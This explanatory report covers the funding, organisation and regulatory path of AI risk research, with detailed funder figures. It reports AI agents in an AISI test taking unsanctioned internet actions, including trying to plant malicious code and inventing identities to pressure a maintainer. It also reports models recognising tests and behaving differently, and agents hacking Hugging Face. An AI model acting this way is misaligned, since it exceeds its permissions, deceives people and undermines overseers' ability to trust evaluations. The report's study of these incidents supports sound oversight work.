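# Who funds and runs research into AI risks, and how its findings reach regulation

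## What is AI risk research, and why does regulation depend on it?

AI risk research measures, explains or reduces serious harms from artificial intelligence. The harms include accidents, misuse (such as a criminal using a model to break into a computer network) and loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Most of the research concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can perform many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples.

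Regulators depend on this research because nobody can determine a model's dangers from its design. Developers train a model on large amounts of data and then find out what it can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that scientists still understand the inner workings of models poorly (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Rules for frontier AI therefore tend to require companies to assess risk, and these rules are only as good as the available assessment methods. The assessments also determine whether a company can deploy a system that cost billions of dollars, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

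The term "systemic risk" causes confusion because its meaning varies between documents. In the AI Act, it means a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The International AI Safety Report uses it for risks that come from widespread use of AI across society, such as job losses.

### The main kinds of research

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation in the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, does all the main kinds of AI risk research, so its work includes an example of each.

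An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. In one capability evaluation, AISI tests whether a model can carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, reports that this model from the US company Anthropic completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed it. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The result is evidence of a danger to small, weakly protected networks, but AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

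Safeguard testing measures how hard it is to get round the protections a developer has built into a model. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, one took experts 40 times as much effort to break as the other. It also found weaknesses in every system it had tested. Safeguards can make misuse much harder, but a law requiring unbreakable safeguards would have excluded all of these systems.

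Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. A familiar failure is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that the phrasing of a user's message changes how sycophantic the answer is. Researchers in the neighbouring field of "control" assume that alignment may be incomplete and look for ways to monitor a running system and intervene.

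To study AI's effects on society, researchers look at the people who use it, because tests of a model alone miss some harms. UK AISI found that over a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. It also runs randomised trials on whether users become emotionally dependent on AI.

Incident analysis looks for the causes of something that went wrong. In the summer of 2026, AISI analysed an incident in its own testing and published the result as an *Incident Report* (2026). It had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several online identities to press a real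 maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI traced the behaviour to several causes, including open internet access, the lack of live monitoring and a faulty prompt that in some runs made the task look impossible by legitimate means. It now requires a justification for internet access in each test and is adding monitoring that can block an agent as it acts.

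### Why the research has to continue

UK AISI also conceded that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models and had been too slow to revisit that judgement as the models improved. A threshold or test that a legislature writes into law becomes outdated in the same way, and a legislature usually takes longer than a laboratory to revise its decisions.

AISI's figures give an idea of how fast AI cyber capability is advancing. Its researchers estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 they estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 their estimate was 4.7 months (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing*, 2026). If the doubling time is *d* months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*)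 in *t* months. If a rule takes two years to go from first draft to enforcement, the horizon would grow 8-fold in that time at the slower rate and about 34-fold at the faster rate.

UK AISI warns against treating the curve as a forecast because the data cover few models and include only six tasks of eight hours or more. But so far the estimates have understated the pace of progress. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both beat the two trends by a wide margin. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the test suite could not measure the limit of its abilities. A later version of the model completed a second simulated attack that the earlier version had failed to complete. This improvement came without a new product launch, so testing only at launch would not have detected it.

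Tests can also mislead while they are still hard enough. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from before a model's release do not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the real world. Some models now recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. The Singapore Consensus cites Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, which found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 remarked on being in a test so often that the results could not provide reliable evidence of its alignment. Results also depend on the computing budget. AISI's time horizons rely on a deliberately low cap, without which success rates are too high for the calculation to work. A law that specified a score but not how to run the test would leave the measurement open to argument.

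Policymakers therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. Continued research eases the dilemma but cannot remove it, because the models keep changing while researchers are still gathering evidence.

### From private grants to government institutes

Private donors paid for the first organised round of grants. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, issued an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial", and the entrepreneur Elon Musk pledged $10 million. That July the institute selected 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Open Philanthropy, a US funder, contributed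 $1,186,000. The subjects included systems that learn human preferences by observation, AI-driven weapons and the economics of automation.

Governments became heavily involved in AI risk research in November 2023. On 1 November, the UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union had agreed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. The next day, in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it announced the world's first AI safety institute, which made a four-month-old taskforce permanent. The United States announced its own institute the same week. Ministers also told the UK Parliament that Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, would lead a "State of the Science" report, which led to the International AI Safety Report. In 2024 the British and American institutes agreed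 to test models jointly, and they tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. The British institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February. The government said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that it would focus on the most serious risks, such as weapons development, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, said the institute's work would not change. Its later work mostly supports his claim. *Our Research Agenda*, which AISI published that May, still covered manipulation of users and systems that act without meaningful human oversight, and in February 2026 AISI announced 60 alignment projects.

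The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. NIST (2025), the federal standards agency that houses the centre, described it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The centre's remit concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

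### Who pays, who studies, who advises and who can compel

Foundations such as Open Philanthropy pay for research, and organisations such as METR, a US non-profit that estimates time horizons for software tasks, carry it out. Advisory bodies assess what others have found. The International AI Safety Report, for example, has an expert panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, and it makes no policy recommendations. Only a body with legal powers can compel a company to act. In the EU, that body is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a briefing by the British think tank BISI.

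Many bodies combine these roles. UK AISI does research, awards grants, briefs policymakers and, by agreement with the companies, tests models before release. It also provides part of the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, although an independent writing team controls the content. CAISI's remit includes both evaluating models under voluntary agreements and representing American interests against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome. Developers study their own models, decide when to release them and take part in advisory work. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, for example, contributed to the Singapore Consensus alongside officials from AISI and the AI Office. There is good reason to include these companies because they know the models best, but it means that the people who summarise the evidence sometimes work for the companies that a rule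 would bind.

### Laws, standards and voluntary commitments

A regulation is binding law, and an authority can penalise a company that breaks it. A standard is a technical document that describes an agreed way to do something, such as run a test. Companies follow it by choice unless a law or contract requires it. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company is not legally required to keep and can usually rewrite.

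The EU and China have chosen regulation, while the United States has favoured other tools that it believes will better promote innovation, according to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's AI policy site. CAISSI's work fits the American approach. NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance for evaluating "uplift", the extra ability a model gives someone attempting a harmful task.

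AI companies' risk management is still mostly voluntary. Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they plan to manage risk as their models improve, but Bengio and colleagues found only a small number of jurisdictions turning such practices into legal duties. Voluntary action can have real effects. Several developers added safeguards to new models that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. But better science is not enough by itself. The Singapore Consensus notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and in those cases the companies lacked a sufficient incentive to use them.

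### The chain from money to rule

A finding has to pass through several hands before it changes what a company must do, and it can get stuck at any point.

1. Money. A government, foundation or company pays for staff and computing power. The funder may change priorities, or the grant may run out before the work is done.
2. Access to models. Researchers often need a model before its release, sometimes with its safety filters switched off. The developer may refuse, or allow too little time.
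3. Finding. Researchers run the test and interpret the result. The test may be too easy or too artificial, or the model may behave differently because it has recognised the test.
4. Synthesis. Experts compare many findings and judge what they add up to. The summary may be out of date on arrival: the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 covers evidence published before December 2025, and AISI's Mythos Preview results came out two months after it.
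5. Decision. A minister, legislature, regulator or company chooses what to do. The person who understands the finding may have no power to act on it, and the person with the power may have other priorities.
6. Revision of the rule. Officials update the threshold, test or duty as new findings arrive. If the law has no quick procedure for this, the old version stays in force while the models move on.

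Some findings can be useful without becoming regulation. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes advice to British businesses on defending their systems. The advice is not legally binding, but the centre can issue it without waiting for a new law.

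## Who pays for AI risk research, and how much?

Foundations, governments and AI companies all pay for AI risk research, and foundations publish the most detail about their spending. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the online grant-making platform Manifund keeps up to date, covers 13 private funders. On 1 November 2026, its figures added up to about $0.57 billion for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounted for 72% of the 2025 total.

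Funders announce money at different stages, which makes their figures hard to compare. A planned sum is a target, a committed sum is a promise to a particular recipient, often spread over several years, and a paid sum has reached the recipient. Most published figures are commitments or plans. Manifund's figures cover AI safety in general, including training courses, policy work and events as well as research.

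Manifund's figures, in millions of dollars, are as follows (a dash means that it gives no figure):

| Funder | Main source of money | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | 409 | 1,000 | The funder's own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donors it advises | 60 | 200 | Target in hiring materials, since removed |
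| Macroscopic | Not stated | 30 | 100 | Upper limit of a plan for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors | – | 100 | Target in a job posting |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | 35 | 64 | Expected payments from its main round |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 | Manifund's estimate |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Jan Beckers | – | 10 | Manifund's estimate from a multi-year pledge |
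| Five smaller funders | Various | 22 | 108 | Mostly estimates |
| Total | | 566 | 1,852 | |

### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving also funds work on global health, farm animal welfare and other causes. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, reported in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025. More than $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures.

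There are three figures for how much it gave to AI safety in 2025, and each uses a different definition:

- $157 million for technical AI safety alone, up from $46 million in 2024, according to the same letter.
- $351 million for technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (training and supporting people who enter the field), up from $168 million in 2024. This figure comes from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), published in September.
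- $409 million in Manifund's count, which adds up the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds.

The highest figure is 2.6 times the lowest, though none of them is a mistake. Any growth rate for this funder needs to use the same definition in both years.

In September 2026 Coefficient said it was on track to commit over $1 billion to the broader AI portfolio that year. It had committed $352 million in August. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also committed $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory. Redwood helped investigate a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers.

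Recipients can spend less in a year than these commitments suggest. Epoch's grant, for example, averages less than $23 million a year. Coefficient says its main constraint is staff time, so more money from its donors would not necessarily lead to more research.

Coefficient also invests in AI and biosecurity companies. By default it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in companies affected by the policy work it funds.

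### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit that owns part of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. At the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing, excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation granted about $41 million in 2025, or roughly 0.02% of its year-end assets. In 2024, before OpenAI's restructuring, the non-profit granted $7.6 million, according to OpenAI's tax filing for that year.

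Manifund counts none of the 2025 grants as AI safety money. In March 2026 the foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. That sum covers medical research, jobs and community programmes as well as "AI resilience", the programme closest to AI risk research.

The resilience programme covers cybersecurity, defences against engineered pandemics, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. In June its head, Wojciech Zaremba, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was "working to finalize" more than $130 million in grants, but by 1 November it had not published a list of them. Manifund's figure of $250 million for 2026 is therefore an estimate based on an announcement.

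Press reports often give larger figures. In December 2026, the Chinese trade publication TMTPost reported that the OpenAI Foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and had paid out several hundred million dollars (*OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元*, 2026). Much of this is for causes other than AI risk research. In September the foundation announced more than $125 million for health and biology datasets (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026), and in October it awarded $50 million to 163 community non-profits (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). It has also promised $25 billion "in the years ahead" for AI resilience and medical research together, but has not said how it will divide the money.

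### The other large funders

Longview Philanthropy, founded in 2018, mostly advises wealthy people on where to give. It directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. Donors usually give the money directly to recipients Longview recommends, though Longview also runs its own funds. It expected to direct $200 million in 2026, according to hiring materials it has since taken down. In a later job posting, it said only that 2026 would be "substantially bigger" than 2025.

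The Astralis Foundation, a British non-profit with a Swedish sister foundation, pools money from more than a dozen donors. It refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, from governments and from political parties active in AI policy. It funds work on AI safety and international cooperation in Asia, including China, and on safety and governance in Europe. Its grantees include the Singapore AI Safety Hub. Astralis gave more than $30 million to over 15 organisations in its first 18 months. By August 2026 it had "mobilized" more than $60 million for the year, which may include money it had raised but not yet granted.

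Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit founded in 2019. Within AI safety, it works on misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between advanced AI systems. It gave $30 million in 2025. In 2026, it plans to give up to $100 million across all its causes, which include animal welfare and democracy.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) started in 2019 with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Most of its grants aim to reduce the risk that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Tallinn's priorities include work on restricting AI, such as liability laws and off-switches. The fund recommended $34 million across 88 grants in 2025. In 2026 Moskovitz joined as a second donor, and the main round grew to $63 million across 115 grants, more than twice the upper end of the fund's estimate. Tallinn is paying $34.1 million of it and Moskovitz $29.0 million. These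 grants are recommendations, and some may still change. In October the fund withdrew one it had already announced.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy fund Schmidt Sciences. It mostly supports academic research, and much of its AI funding goes towards beneficial uses of AI and faster progress in the field. Its safety programme gave $10 million to 27 projects in 2025. Three further calls for proposals closed in 2026, covering trustworthy AI, interpretability (explaining how models work internally) and the safety of systems with several AI agents. It had announced no winners from these calls by 1 November.

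The newest large pledge comes from Germany, where the technology investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million to the GTR AI Safety Fund in September 2026. The commitment runs over three to seven years, or about €7 million to €17 million a year. The fund supports individuals and young organisations working on subjects such as loss of control, cybersecurity and international agreements. Its parent foundation in Berlin has made grants since 2023, including to Apollo Research.

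### Why the totals are uncertain

Both of Manifund's totals count some money twice. In 2025 Coefficient granted BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants, $25.6 million over three years. If BlueDot passes some of this on, the money appears under both names. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made $2.8 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors give jointly. Even if all of BlueDot's expected $11 million for 2026 came from Coefficient, the three overlaps would add up to about $16 million, less than 1% of the total.

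Definitions make a much bigger difference. Manifund includes $85 million from Coefficient's fund for "global catastrophic risks opportunities". Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes the fund as supporting work outside Coefficient's dedicated AI and biosecurity funds, although AI is one of its two main subjects. Without this $85 million, the 2025 total falls to $481 million. If Coefficient's share is limited to its narrowest figure, $157 million for technical AI safety, the total falls to about $314 million, though the other funders' figures still include some work that is not research.

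The 2026 total has a further problem because most of it rests on forecasts. Funders had listed or named grants worth about $0.6 billion by 1 November:

- $287 million in Coefficient's public database;
- about $240 million in three large Coefficient grants missing from that database;
- $63 million in SFF recommendations;
- about $17 million from BlueDot, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund.

The remaining two-thirds of the $1.85 billion may well arrive. Coefficient publishes its grants late, and its commitments in August alone exceeded everything its database showed for the year. But some of its grants run for several years, so recipients will spend some of the 2026 money in 2027 or later.

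Manifund's totals leave out governments, the research that AI companies do themselves, and the Future of Life Institute, which made eight grants worth $7.1 million in 2025. They also include no 2025 figure for Astralis, which may have paid out part of its first $30 million that year.

Funding has still grown a lot by any of these measures. Manifund's separate database of grants, which goes back to 2007, had recorded $3.5 billion in AI safety funding by November 2026. The amount expected for 2026 alone is more than half that total.

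### How concentrated the money is

Coefficient's share of Manifund's total is 72% for 2025 (409/566) and 54% for 2026 (1,000/1,852). Economists also measure concentration by adding the squares of all funders' shares. Dividing one by this sum gives the number of equally large funders that would produce the same concentration, which is 1.8 for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026.

The apparent improvement depends on uncertain figures for the OpenAI Foundation and Longview. If neither gave anything to AI safety in 2026, Coefficient's share would be 71%, almost the same as in 2025.

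Counting funders also hides how much of the money comes from the same people. Moskovitz is the main donor behind Coefficient, is paying 46% of SFF's 2026 main round and pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. But up to a fifth of the money Coefficient directed in 2025 came from other donors. If that proportion also held for its AI grants, Moskovitz and Tuna provided about 58% of Manifund's 2025 total through Coefficient.

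The field depends so heavily on one couple that it is vulnerable to a change in their priorities or wealth. It lost a large donor in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt and the the fund it backed, the FTX Future Fund, closed. The fund had given tens of millions of dollars to AI safety that year.

New donors could reduce this dependence, but many of them would owe their wealth to AI companies. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Donors who gave away 10% of that each year would give about $37 billion annually, which Berger rounded to "$40-ish" billion in a discussion with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The estimate covers all causes and assumes that the listings go ahead. If 1% of the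 annual giving went to AI risk research, it would add $370 million a year, more than Coefficient's technical AI safety grants in 2025.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming dependent on the valuations of AI companies. This is true of the expected money but less true of existing grants, most of which still come from a Facebook fortune. A fall in AI shares would therefore mainly threaten the expansion that research organisations are now planning for.

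### Public money

Governments fund their own institutes as well as outside grants, so a list of grants includes only part of their spending. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became AISI. Ten of Manifund's 13 private funders each expect to give less than that in 2026.

American public grants for outside researchers can be much smaller than the largest private ones. AI Forge, a programme of the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offers universities about $1.5 million per project for one year. Coefficient's grant to Resolution would pay for more than 100 such projects. AI Forge works with the US testing centre at NIST and covers interpretability, control and the reliability of AI systems.

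Some programmes mix public and private money. AISI's Alignment Project has over £27 million, and its backers include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. They have not published how much each contributed, so outsiders cannot tell how much comes from taxpayers.

Berger told Smith that philanthropy should pay for technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators could later hire the experts. He said that government institutes had struggled to keep staff. Berger runs a foundation, so he has an interest in this argument, but Redwood is a good example of it. Redwood depends on philanthropy, and OpenAI called on it when OpenAI's own agents broke into another company's systems.

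### What companies spend

AI companies do a lot of safety research themselves but disclose little about what it costs. OpenAI co-founder Zaremba writes that AI companies invest "substantial resources" in model safety but gives no figure.

An outsider can make a rough estimate by multiplying the number of researchers by their average pay, and then by a factor for overheads such as computing, offices and benefits:

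cost = researchers × average pay × overhead factor

If a company has 100 safety researchers who earn $300,000 on average, and overheads double the cost, the team costs $60 million a year. But Coefficient Giving notes that safety staff at big AI companies could earn millions a year. At $1 million each, the same team would cost $200 million, and three such teams would cost more than all the grants in Manifund's 2025 total. These inputs are only illustrative. Large experiments could raise the total to well over twice the salaries, and outsiders don't know how much computing power a company sets aside for safety.

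Even if companies published full accounts, their figures for safety spending would depend on what they counted as safety. Training a model to follow instructions is alignment research, but it also makes the model a better product, so a company could report a high or low figure for the same work.

Companies disclose more about their support for outside research, much of which is in kind. In October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia committed computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years, an average of $50 million a year, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, offers up to $50,000 per project in credits for its own model-training service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Researchers cannot pay salaries with such gifts, and the supplier may value them at more than they cost to provide.

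Cash grants from industry have been smaller. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, set up a fund of just over $10 million in 2023. It had distributed most of the money by the end of 2025 and appears to be winding the fund down. In September 2026 Mercor, whose business includes AI training data, offered $5 million for safety research.

### Comparison with the industry's capital spending

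Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $410 billion in 2025 on capital investments, which are long-lived assets such as data centres and the chips inside them, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The funders in Manifund's 2025 total gave $1 for every $720 of that spending.

The full $1.85 billion for 2026 would be 0.26% of the expected $725 billion. If only the $0.6 billion in grants that funders had listed or named by November is counted, the ratio would be 0.08%, lower than in 2025.

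Foundations could not pay for computing power on the companies' scale, so independent researchers who want to study the largest models have to get access from the companies or through a government that has negotiated it.

The percentage does not show how much AI risk research is needed, or that raising it would make AI safe. Testing a model usually costs far less than building it. Some of the capital spending has little to do with frontier models, since Amazon builds warehouses and all four companies run other online services. The foundation total leaves out public money and what the companies spend on their own safety teams. The share of each company's research budget that goes to safety would be a more useful measure, but outsiders cannot calculate it until companies publish their safety spending and total research budgets using common definitions.

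## How is the research organised and kept going?

University groups, non-profit institutes, government laboratories and teams inside AI companies all do AI risk research. They differ in access to frontier models, computing power and freedom to choose a subject. University groups and non-profit institutes have to keep applying for grants, so how funders award them affects which research happens and how long it lasts.

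### Where researchers work

Universities employ researchers in many subjects, including some that a specialist AI institute may lack. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, for example, describes 20 projects in a British grant programme, three of which involved researchers from the University of Oxford. One Oxford team proposed ways to test and certify AI agents that operate a computer. In another project, Nick Hawes and Ruth Chang planned to study how AI systems should handle hard choices. Each grant was worth up to £200,000 for about a year's work. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended a grant of $311,000 to a different Oxford group, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. University research on AI risk often depends on small grants like these, and few academic groups can afford experiments on large models.

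Government laboratories have better access to leading models. AISI, for example, has priority access and has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But it belongs to a government department, so ministers can change its budget or research topics.

Company teams can study a model while their employer is still training it, and they don't need outside grants. But their employer decides what they work on and publish. Companies may also neglect research that is years away from a product. DARPA (2026), the US defence research agency, says its programme will focus on long-term research for national security and show companies how they could invest in it later.

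Non-profit institutes can choose their own subjects and hire full-time researchers, but they have to raise the money themselves. FAR.AI, which started in 2022 and has offices in Berkeley, California, secured more than $30 million in funding commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its main supporters were Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. The institute planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year and to start a policy team. It did not say how much each funder committed or over what period, so the sum can't be treated as an annual budget.

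FAR.AI argues that having several funders protects its independence and helps it survive if one of them leaves. The amount of protection depends on how much of its funding comes from the largest funder.

FAR.AI tested whether models would try to persuade people of harmful ideas, and found that Google's Gemini would argue for mass violence in a conversation but refused the same request when it was made directly. Google then built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points, according to Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving. Founders Pledge has a stake in this account because it is giving FAR.AI $500,000 to develop similar evaluations for the EU AI Office, which it says lacks the capacity to enforce the relevant standards without such help.

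### Ways of giving money

In an open call, a funder publishes a subject and a deadline, and anyone eligible can apply. The British programme that supported the Oxford projects received over 300 applications. More than 150 outside reviewers cut these to 82, an expert panel assessed the shortlist, and AISI chose the final 20. Other recent calls were about as competitive:

| Call | Applications | Awards | Success rate |
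|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's Systemic AI Safety Grants | Over 300 | 20 | Under 7% |
| grantmaking.ai, 2026 | 581 | 33 | 6% |
| Corrigibility Research Fund, first round of 2026 | Over 100 | 8 | Under 8% |

Open calls can find people the funder has never heard of, but more than nine in ten applicants to these three calls wrote a proposal and received no funding. The awards can also be small. The 33 projects in the grantmaking.ai round, which Manifund hosted, received about $30,000 each.

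Some funders decide on grants more quickly. When AISI opened its £5 million Challenge Fund in March 2025, it promised decisions within 12 weeks on grants of up to £200,000, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. BlueDot Impact takes an average of five days to decide on its smallest grants, of up to $20,000.

Many of the largest funders look for recipients themselves. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research, and Astralis does not accept unsolicited requests. This suits large grants, where a funder wants to know the organisation well, but it can miss researchers outside the funder's network. In September 2026 Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, which combines this approach with an open call. Coefficient published a list of organisations it would like to exist and invited founders to start them,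 with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

Regranting means giving individuals a budget and letting them make grants on their own judgement. SFF gives about 40 such people, whom it calls speculators, roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each. They approved over $8 million in April and May 2026. A speculator can act without a committee, so a promising project may receive money within weeks, but one person's mistake is enough to waste the grant.

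Prizes reward finished work. SFF has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for AI companies that begin inspecting one another's security under independent supervision. The inspections would look for dangers that arise before a model's release, such as an agent escaping its test environment. The donor pays nothing if nobody succeeds, but participants have to fund the work first. SFF says it will also consider grants for planned inspections, which would help with these upfront costs.

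Companies can donate computing power instead of money. Nvidia values its five-year pledge to British research at an average of $50 million a year, more than the entire first round of the Alignment Project, Britain's main alignment grant programme.

Multi-year core support, such as Coefficient's three-year grant to BlueDot, pays for an organisation as a whole, so its managers can decide how to spend the money and can change course when a project fails. SFF's grants are also mostly for general support, but many include matching pledges, which SFF's donor pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. These pledges made up about $9.7 million of the $34.3 million SFF recommended in 2025, including $719,000 of the $919,000 for FAR.AI. SFF wants them to bring in new donors and make recipients less dependent on it, but a recipient can't safely hire anyone with the money until those donors appear.

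### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) leads the Alignment Project, an international fund launched in 2025. In its first round, the fund awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

The fund pools money and other support from 16 organisations. They include:

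- public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, such as the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the British research agency ARIA;
- OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services;
- charitable and private funders, such as Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

Four of the backers are therefore companies that build or sell AI, which raises a question about the programme's independence.

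Besides cash, the project offers recipients cloud computing and credits for using commercial models, which allow academics to run experiments that their universities could not normally pay for. AISI's alignment researchers help plan the work and discuss problems as they arise. The fund is open to many disciplines, from computer science to cognitive science, so some recipients are likely to be new to alignment and to need this advice. Private backers may also invest in projects that could become businesses.

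The pooled fund lets smaller governments support alignment research without recruiting their own reviewers and advisers. Applications have closed, and a second round is not guaranteed. AISI says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. A team whose project succeeds may therefore have to apply to a new funder to continue.

### How the S-process divides money

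SFF uses an unusual method called the S-process, short for "simulation process". Its evaluators, called recommenders, estimate how valuable an extra dollar would be to a project, given how much the project already has, rather than voting on applications or proposing a sum for each one. This value normally falls as the project receives more. For example, the first $100,000 might pay for an essential researcher, and the third $100,000 for a better office.

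For each project *j*, evaluator *i* supplies a function *v*ᵢⱼ(*x*), the value of the next dollar to the project when it already has *x* dollars. An algorithm cycles through the evaluators, each time giving the next slice of that evaluator's budget to the project where the evaluator values the next dollar most.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have $200,000 to allocate, in slices of $100,000. They value each dollar in a slice as follows:

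| | Ana, first slice | Ana, second slice | Ben, first slice | Ben, second slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project X | 10 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Project Y | 8 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Project Z | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 |

1. Ana's highest value is 10, so Project X gets $100,000.
2. Ben's highest value is 8, so Project Z gets $100,000.
3. Ana now values more money for X at 6 and the first money for Y at 8, so Y gets $100,000.
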